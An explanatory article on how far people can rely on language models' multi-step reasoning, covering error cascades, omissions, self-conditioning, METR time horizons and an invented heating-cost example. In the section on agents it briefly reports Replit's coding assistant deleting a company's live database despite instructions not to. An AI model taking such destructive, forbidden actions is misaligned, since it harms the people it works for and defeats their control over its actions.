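# Relying on language models' reasoning: cascading errors, omissions and how to check for both

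## What relying on a model's reasoning requires

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them questions that take many steps to answer, such as which of two heating systems costs less to run, how to treat a patient, or why a program keeps crashing. A step is one unit of the answer, for example a calculation, an inference or an action the model takes with a tool. Two failures matter most to anyone acting on the answer. An early mistake can cause errors in the steps that build on it, and the answer can leave out something important. Even models that are good at solving hard problems fail in both ways.

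### How a model writes a multi-step answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes generation as a loop in which the software around the model picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The same network runs every time, as Højer (2025) stresses in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, and no separate logic module takes over when the problem gets hard.

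Whatever a model writes becomes part of its input. Suppose a model is working out a gas bill and writes that a house will burn 10,800 kWh of gas, when the right figure is 13,333. The next step multiplies by the price, £0.06 per kWh, and gets £648. The multiplication is correct, but the bill should be about £800. Researchers call this an error cascade, in which one mistake makes the results of later steps wrong even when the model carries out those steps perfectly.

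Training does not obviously prepare a model to continue from its own text. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. In use, a growing share of the text it continues is its own. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), a mathematical study, notes that the standard training objective does not seem to account for this feedback loop. Its main result is that the training data contain enough information in principle to stop errors from growing, but there is a limit to how close any computationally efficient method can get to that.

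An early mistake doesn't always make the final answer wrong, because a model can write a few lines later that a result looks too low and start again. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, treat this ability to test an approach and spot its errors as a large part of what separates recent models from older ones. An early mistake still puts everything that depends on it at risk, and how fast these risks add up as the work gets longer needs to be measured.

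### Traces, reasoning models and agents

A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text it writes before or within its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates the practice of eliciting this text to 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. This may help partly because the loop described above makes each written result available to the next step.

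A reasoning model writes a long trace without any such prompting, because its training rewarded outputs of that kind. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual training method. The model receives a question and writes a trace followed by a clearly marked answer. A formal checker tests the answer, and the training software adjusts the model so that outputs with correct answers become more likely. Typically nothing tests the trace, so a faulty one that happens to end in the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

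A model's reasoning trace may not show how it reached its answer. Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps in a trace had minimal effect on the model's answers to mathematics questions. The researchers it interviewed agreed that results from smaller open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish raw traces. It is safer for someone deciding whether to act to treat each step as a claim that may be true or false, regardless of how much it affected the answer.

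An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches the web, runs code, edits files or issues refunds, and the result of each action goes back into the text it continues. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish tool calls from traces because a tool call has a meaning outside the model. Tool calls also have consequences outside the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to. A model can correct a wrong sum later in its trace, but that may be too late to prevent damage from a wrong action.

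### Whether models reason, and whether to rely on them

Much of the public argument about language models confuses whether a model can reason with whether its answers are good enough to act on. Critics see a model fail a child's puzzle and conclude that it only mimics reasoning and so deserves no trust, while enthusiasts draw the opposite conclusions when another model wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

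Højer is among those who deny that models reason. On this view a model is a function from a text to the probabilities of the next token, and training fits that function to the statistics of its data. Where the output looks logical, it follows regularities in the data, and nothing guarantees consistency. Højer puts this in a form that turns out to be useful. Take a rule of logic and a pair $(x, y)$ in which $y$ follows from $x$ by that rule. The model respects the rule to the extent that

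$$P(y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every such pair, and a $\delta$ above zero measures how imperfect its "reasoning" is. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) has a homelier version: the model resembles a student who has seen many worked solutions and fits a new problem to the familiar format.

Kempt and Lavie reply that imitating someone who thinks aloud, then testing and revising the result, is itself a form of reasoning, even without human understanding behind it. Millière and Buckner reject a common sceptical argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, which they call the redescription fallacy. A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system can do after training. The difference between models and people may also be smaller than either side assumes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*,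 gave everyday common-sense problems to 46 models and two groups of people and found similar patterns of response. The parts of the models that produced this similarity were more sensitive to a problem's content than to its abstract structure, which led Studdiford and Lupyan to suggest that people also rely heavily on pattern matching.

Even if the defenders are right, that isn't enough reason to rely on the answers. Even Kempt and Lavie call simulated reasoning brittle, and people get sums wrong and forget things even though they reason. If Højer is right instead, the answers could still be reliable, because $\delta$ is a quantity that could be large for one sort of step and negligible for another. We can't learn which steps have a large $\delta$ by arguing about the nature of reasoning. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, a Google system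 that predicts the shapes of proteins through statistical associations that nobody can spell out. It writes no trace, and biologists use it because its predictions hold up.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is the most secure case of relying on a model's reasoning. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so it could be verified without deciding whether Claude reasons. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gave four grounds for full confidence: the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude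 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that further machine checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

Few answers come with a checker like that, and a model's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. In the same month, EconoTimes reported OpenAI's estimates of how often coding agents complete research work without human help, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026): 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

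### What reliance depends on

Whether to rely on an answer depends on how often answers of that kind are wrong, how much harm a wrong one would do, and whether somebody would catch it in time.

A single error rate doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks each time or at random. A user who knows which tasks a model gets wrong can avoid giving it those tasks, but if the same number of failures fall at random, the user has to check every answer. Rabanser and colleagues measured this consistency by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of agent tasks. If a model succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2p - 1)^2$, which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. Consistency was low across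 all the models, and the smaller ones often matched or beat the larger. Overall reliability scores improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up each, and the researchers acknowledge that the choice of measures is partly subjective.

To account for harm, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the breach, and they keep the result out of their overall average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look excellent on average.

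The chance of catching a mistake can matter as much as the mistake rate. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Out of 100 tasks, it gets ten wrong. If a reviewer catches eight of those mistakes, two take effect; without a reviewer, all ten do. The catch rate of eight in ten is only illustrative, and a real reviewer may do much worse. Even with a person in the loop, wrong or incomplete answers can be accepted, which is called overreliance.

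### Errors of commission and omissions

Medicine has established terms for the two ways advice can fail, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) applies them to models that answer doctors' questions about patients. An error of commission is something false or harmful in the answer, such as a recommendation for the wrong drug. An omission is something important missing from the answer, such as a test the patient needs.

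Each has a matching measure:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{right items in the answer}}{\text{all items in the answer}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{right items in the answer}}{\text{all items the answer should contain}}$$

Errors of commission lower an answer's precision and omissions lower its recall, so an answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A doctor who recommends nothing makes no errors of commission, but Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of their cases. The models they tested made far more severe errors of omission than of commission.

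A checker can estimate precision by going through what the answer contains, but estimating recall requires a list of what it should contain, which has to come from another source. To make such a list, Wu and colleagues had panels of specialists rate thousands of possible actions.

### An invented example: heating a house

The gas bill above belongs to a longer example, invented along with all its prices. A household needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year and asks a model whether a gas boiler or a heat pump would cost less to run. The boiler has an efficiency of 0.90. The heat pump delivers 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity. The model answers in five steps:

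1. Gas needed: 12,000 × 0.90 = 10,800 kWh.
2. Cost of gas at £0.06 per kWh: £648 a year.
3. Electricity needed: 12,000 ÷ 3 = 4,000 kWh.
4. Cost of electricity at £0.25 per kWh: £1,000 a year.
5. Comparison: the heat pump costs £352 a year more.

Step 1 is wrong. A boiler with an efficiency of 0.90 turns each unit of gas into 0.9 units of heat, so the model should have divided 12,000 by 0.90 to get 13,333 kWh, which costs £800. The model's calculation implies that the boiler gives out more energy than it takes in. Steps 2 and 5 are also wrong because they depend on step 1, although their arithmetic is correct. Steps 3 and 4 do not depend on step 1, and they are right.

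The answer also omits that the household could sign up for an electricity tariff of £0.18 per kWh, which would bring the heat pump's cost down to £720.

| | Electricity at £0.25: pump costs £1,000 | Electricity at £0.18: pump costs £720 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gas cost as the model gave it: £648** | Pump £352 dearer | Pump £72 dearer |
| **Gas cost corrected: £800** | Pump £200 dearer | Pump £80 cheaper |

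Only the bottom right-hand cell favours the heat pump. Correcting only the division leaves the pump £200 dearer, and supplying only the tariff leaves it £72 dearer. Either failure alone is enough to lead the household to the wrong choice. Worse, someone who fixes one of them and redoes the sum will get the same recommendation, and may well take that as a sign that it is robust.

In the original answer, two of the five steps are right, so precision is 0.4. Once the household corrects the division and reworks the steps that depend on it, all five are true at the £0.25 price and precision rises to 1. But if a good answer should also have included the pump's cost on the cheaper tariff, recall is still only five out of six, and the answer to the household's question depends on the missing item. Checking the answer line by line can expose the bad division but not the cheaper tariff, because the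 answer never mentions it. To find it, somebody has to ask which electricity prices are available to this household and look for the answer outside the model's text.

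## Estimating how reliability falls as the work gets longer

The quickest estimate of the risk in a multi-step answer starts from the chance $p$ that any one step is right. Suppose that this chance is the same for every step, that a mistake in one step doesn't affect the odds for the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance that all $t$ steps are right is then $p$ multiplied by itself $t$ times:

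$$P(\text{all } t \text{ steps right}) = p^t$$

The heating answer had five steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right would get all five right about 95% of the time, but it would get 100 steps right only 37% of the time.

The same rule gives the horizon length, which is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a stated success rate $s$. Setting $p^t = s$ and taking logarithms gives $t \ln p = \ln s$, so

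$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For even odds, $s = 0.5$ and $\ln s = -0.693$. With $p = 0.99$, $\ln p$ is $-0.01005$ and the horizon is about 69 steps. With $p = 0.999$, it is about 693 steps. When errors are rare, $\ln p$ is very close to minus the error rate, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Reducing the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon about ten times as long.

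| Chance that a step is right | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 4 | 1 | under 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 51 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 513 | 100 |

A 50% chance of being right is a poor basis for acting on anything important, and the number of steps a model can be trusted with falls quickly as the required reliability rises. If the whole answer needs to be right 99% of the time, a model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right can be trusted for only ten steps.

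Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from this formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks negligible on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of task a model can finish. If each new model halves the error rate of the last, that length will grow exponentially while scores on short questions barely rise.

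### LeCun's argument that compounding dooms these models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had drawn a much gloomier conclusion from the same arithmetic. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing token by token). He argued that if every new token carries a fixed risk of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. Better training can lower the risk per token, but under these assumptions a long enough answer will still almost certainly fail.

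The multiplication is not in dispute, so the argument depends on its assumptions, which are strong. Under them, a 10,000-token answer would have a 50% chance of being right only if the risk per token were about one in 14,000 or lower. Reasoning models do write traces that long and reach right answers, so either the risk is that small or at least one assumption is wrong.

The assumption that models never repair a mistake is the easiest to reject, because reasoning models do go back and change wrong results. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that agents could finish longer tasks mainly because they had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that models may correct themselves, and adopt the assumption only to get a simple formula.

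The assumption that errors are independent also fails, because mistakes cluster on particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and succeeded on some attempts but not others on the rest.

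When errors cluster in certain tasks, flawless runs are more common than the product rule predicts from the average accuracy. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of a user's tasks and 98.1% on the other half, for an average of 99%. If each task takes 100 steps, the model completes about 90% of the first half without error and 15% of the second, or 53% overall, compared with the 37% predicted from the average. The user gets more flawless runs overall than LeCun's argument implies, but fewer in the second half.

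The remaining assumption is that accuracy stays constant. If accuracy falls as the work goes on, a $p$ measured on short tasks is too high for long ones, so the product rule overestimates reliability.

### Models that make more mistakes after making some

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that would be hard almost only because of its length. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, because the researchers gave it the dictionary and told it which word to look up. It only had to carry out a plan that was already settled, which they call execution.

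They tested open models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The models answered directly, without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of getting every total right fell below 50% within 15 turns. For a model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

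Part of the explanation is that accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Inherited errors therefore didn't count against later turns, and the drop came from the models making new mistakes more often.

There were two likely causes. Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. They might also do worse because the input contains their own mistakes. Since they are trained to continue text in the most likely way, they may follow a run of wrong totals with another wrong total. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a set in which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They varied the error rate and kept the length of the history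 the same.

The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which shows that length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. This second effect is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes once its own earlier mistakes are in its context.

Larger models overcame only the first problem. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, but they too got worse as the researchers added errors.

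Even a modest rise in the error rate makes a flawless run much less likely over a long task. Suppose a model starts with an error rate of 1% per step. If the rate stays there, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37%. If it climbs steadily to 5% by the last step, the chance is about 5%, and the 50% horizon drops from 69 steps to 39. A constant rate of 3%, the average over the whole run, would give almost the same 5%. These rates are invented, but they show why a spot check of the first few steps can be misleading, since it would suggest a rate of about 1% rather than 3%.

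### Whether reasoning models avoid the problem

Sinha and colleagues repeated the altered-history test on the reasoning versions of Qwen3, and self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken a model's tendency to continue the text it sees. The other possible reason is that the software removes the model's reasoning traces from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. When the researchers read the traces, they found no references to earlier answers.

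Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't cure the problem, and neither did asking models to recheck their previous total at every turn. Rechecking helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text used up the space available for the conversation, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck. Hiding all but the most recent turns did help, since a model can't imitate mistakes that aren't in its context. That works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest figure from earlier turns, but it wouldn't work for a legal analysis whose conclusion depends on a definition given 40 turns earlier.

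A trace also lets a model do far more in a single turn. In a second experiment, the researchers gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a trace, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't get beyond six words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 handled more than 100. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the product rule, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected mistake in every 10,000 steps, and Claude's to about one in 1,900.

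The step counts are out of date, because they come from the leading models of 2025 and several generations have followed. They also apply only to adding up numbers from a list. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient. In real work, an agent chooses among many possible actions, several plans may be correct, and the difficulty changes from step to step. They also describe their results as observations about current models, which further training could change. They tested whether a trace prevents self-conditioning only on the Qwen3 family.

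There is some evidence of the same pattern outside the laboratory task. The researchers read records of failed runs on three tests of agents and looked for cases in which an agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. They classified roughly 20% of failures this way on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. This classification is subjective, as they acknowledge, so the percentages are much weaker evidence than the altered-history test.

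### Following a written procedure

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a harder kind of arithmetic. Each model received two numbers and a written procedure of 5 to 95 steps. Every step combined two earlier results by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the model had to return the result of the last step. A conventional program computed the correct answers for all 55,000 examples.

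On average, the 15 models' first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. The models ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and most were reasoning models. The largest were OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Panda and colleagues did not test the commercial models that most people would use for demanding work.

The product rule doesn't fit these two numbers. A success rate of 63% over five steps implies that each step is right about 91% of the time. At that rate a model would complete 95 steps only once in about 6,500 attempts, but these models did so once in five. The reason is probably the clustering described above. The averages combine models that did badly at every length with others that started well and then fell by more than 55 percentage points. They also combine easy procedures with hard ones. Success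 rates were about 35 points higher for procedures made only of additions or subtractions than for those made only of multiplications or divisions, where results can grow to nearly 200 digits. Successes at 95 steps therefore come disproportionately from the stronger models and the easier procedures.

Many of the failures were missing answers or skipped steps rather than arithmetic errors. Between the shortest and the longest procedures, the share of outputs with a readable final answer fell by about 25 percentage points, which may account for more than half of the overall decline. As procedures got longer, the written trace more often had fewer steps than the procedure. gpt-oss-120b frequently gave an answer near the start of its output without writing out the intermediate steps. Average accuracy also fell by almost 24 percentage points when a step could use any of the previous seven results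 instead of only the latest ones.

A missing answer is a nuisance, but a skipped step is more dangerous because it can still lead to a plausible number that someone acts on. The only sign of trouble may be that the trace has 88 steps for a procedure that has 95, which is quick to check by counting.

The models hardly ever replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Panda and colleagues rescored the outputs, counting each as correct if any of its answers was right instead of only the first, and the results were almost identical. The models could still have corrected mistakes in their traces before giving a first answer.

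### One result, two readings

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing length and difficulty. The models solved the small versions but failed on the large ones, in some tests even when the prompt contained the full procedure for solving the puzzle. The title reflects the researchers' interpretation that the models weren't really reasoning, because a system that understood the solution to a small puzzle should be able to apply it to a larger one, and one that could reason should be able to follow a procedure it was given.

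Sinha and colleagues reply that the models already had the correct plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. That looks more like an error in execution than a failure to find the plan, and it would explain why giving the models the procedure didn't help.

One of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, shows how slips could produce such a result. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never repairs an error. It would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks (127 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). A graph of these success rates against the number of disks would seem to show the model reaching a limit to its understanding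 at around ten disks, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

The running-sum experiment doesn't settle the dispute. It shows that slips in execution are enough to make a model fail at a long task even when it has the plan, but other problems may have caused the failures on the puzzles. A model could also follow a familiar pattern for the first hundred moves and not know how to continue when the pattern ends, and the record of its moves might look much the same. Panda and colleagues mention follow-up work in which performance on such puzzles varied substantially with the design of the task, which doesn't fit either explanation neatly.

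Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time, such as letting the model write a short program that generates the moves and having a computer run it. If execution is the problem, the model should do much better this way, but if it doesn't understand the puzzle, its program will be wrong too. A user can likewise ask for a program when a long calculation matters. The program may be 20 lines long where the written calculation has 500 steps, so the model has fewer chances to make a mistake, and the computer won't make slips when it runs the program.

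Both camps agree that the long answers were wrong. Whichever explanation is right, success on a small version of a problem is a poor predictor of success on a large one.

### Measuring length in human working time

Few real tasks divide into equal, countable steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster.

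METR times professionals on a set of software tasks, has each agent attempt every task several times, and fits a curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $P$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the human time. The number $\alpha$ is higher for a more capable model, and $\beta$ is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. Nothing in this method requires the model to fail at a constant rate per step or prevents it from repairing its mistakes. METR checks only whether the finished work passes.

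Horizons have grown very quickly. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, from November 2026, is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That news report, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relies partly on The Information. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgment.

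The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the November update used a set with longer ones. The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set and relied on an expert's estimate for those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

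The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A user can't assume that a 5-minute task is much safer to delegate than a 25-minute one.

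The 50% horizon is little help in deciding which tasks to hand over without checking. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The product rule gives a rough estimate instead. If the risk of failure were constant over time, the 99% horizon would be about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Even this is probably too high, because GPT-5's results show that a model can fail every time on some tasks well within its reach on average, and shortening the task doesn't remove that kind of failure.

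### Success rates in real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with an automatic test of success. Ordinary work often has none of these. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's own researchers and the coding agents they use. EconoTimes quotes its estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

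These figures are far below what METR's would suggest for models of the same period. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two at a success rate of 80% and found that horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally. Naam is a commentator arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, and the comparison converts scores from another index into METR's hours, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Some gap is to be expected anyway, because OpenAI's measure counts stopping to ask a question as needing human help, and a company's research code is messier than a test. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, covering an earlier OpenAI report, states that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

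In OpenAI's figures, success falls less with length than the product rule predicts. Tasks of about three hours succeed 46% of the time, so by that rule six-hour tasks should succeed 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the time. The actual figure is 35%. As with the arithmetic procedures, the likely reason is that some tasks are well within the agents' abilities at either length, while others are beyond them at both.

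The kind of task mattered much more than its length. Doubling the length lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, but the rate was 54 points lower for writing the code that runs finished models (25%) than for monitoring training runs (79%). An overall success rate for tasks of a certain length could therefore be much too high or too low for a particular task. A record of how the model did on 20 similar tasks, including how many needed someone to step in, would be a better starting point than any published horizon.

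## Where the first error occurs and what follows from it

Several studies support checking the beginning of a long answer first, since everything after it may depend on it. Others find that late mistakes do more harm.

The idea that early mistakes are the dangerous ones goes back to 2023, when Muru Zhang and colleagues published *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a large number is prime. The models usually answered yes or no first and gave their reasons afterwards. When the answer was wrong, they supported it with false statements, for instance that the number was divisible by some smaller one. When asked about those statements separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact, snowballed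 in the sense that the models made errors they could have avoided if they hadn't already given the wrong answer.

Reasoning models write their reasons before their verdict, which avoids the problem of committing to a verdict first. A mistake inside the reasoning trace could still have the same effect on whatever comes after it, and most of the newer studies examine mistakes of this kind.

### Evidence that the beginning matters most

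In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had two open reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, write 64 traces for each of 60 competition mathematics questions. They treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. Then they made the model answer from that step alone, and if the answer was wrong, they counted the step as wrong. In the full traces, final answers were 40% less accurate after a wrong first step than after a right one.

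This is a correlation, and the difficulty of the questions may explain part of it, since a problem hard enough to cause an error in a model's first attempt is likely to cause one in its second. When the researchers dropped the questions that a model always or never got right and sorted the rest by difficulty, the fall was still 33% on the easiest group and 43% on the hardest. Their "first step" is also much longer than a line of working. In a later experiment, the faulty first steps averaged 1,355 tokens, or roughly two pages, which is enough for a whole attempt at a problem.

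Liao and colleagues tested for cause and effect by planting errors. They took a correct solution that a model had written, changed the final answer by 1 or 10 wherever it appeared in the working, and put the altered solution at the start of a new trace. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time when it continued from the original solution and 28.5% of the time when it continued from the altered one. The other model's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

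They then gave eight open models real faulty openings to 53 questions. Most scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than they did without an opening. The largest, Qwen3-235B, scored the same, but solved only 47.2% of the questions either way. The researchers had kept only openings from which two smaller models failed to recover, yet the losses were still much smaller than the 40% in the first experiment. This suggests that hard questions account for some of that figure. The models also did badly on these questions without a faulty opening, so they had less accuracy to lose.

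Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make themselves. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. They split its reasoning traces on competition mathematics into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro marked each segment valid or invalid, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of the points where a valid trace became invalid were in the first 30% of the trace.

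That figure probably exaggerates how early the errors came. Wrong traces were much longer than right ones because the model kept writing after its mistake. An error at segment 20 of a solution that should have taken 40 segments comes halfway through, but if the model continues to segment 100, the error appears at the 20% mark.

Counts of first errors also lean towards the beginning for a purely statistical reason. A trace can have its first error at step 50 only if the previous 49 steps were right. If every step has the same chance $q$ of being wrong, then among 100-step traces with at least one error, the share whose first error falls in the first 30 steps is

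$$\frac{1-(1-q)^{30}}{1-(1-q)^{100}}$$

This share is 41% when $q$ is 1% and 79% when $q$ is 5%. A weak model could therefore produce a figure near 85% even if its early steps were no more error-prone than its late ones.

In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) recorded GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working as agents on 124 scientific tasks each. In 68.1% of the 116 runs that contained an error, the first error came at the first tool call. Bansal and Balaji acknowledge that this is partly due to the test's design, since an agent's first substantial action is usually a tool call. The runs were also short, with a median of two steps. Software identified the errors by searching for error messages and phrases such as "let me correct", so it would have missed a bad inference that the model never remarked on.

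Many of these errors did little harm. Claude made about 30 times as many per run as GPT-5.4 (2.5 against 0.08), and two-thirds of Claude's errors were misuses of a tool. Yet Claude succeeded on 83.9% of tasks and GPT-5.4 succeeded on 88.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, so the model can try again right away.

### Evidence that late errors do more damage

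Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small non-reasoning model, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They took correct solutions, changed a number or swapped an operator (such as plus for minus) in one step, and had the model continue from there.

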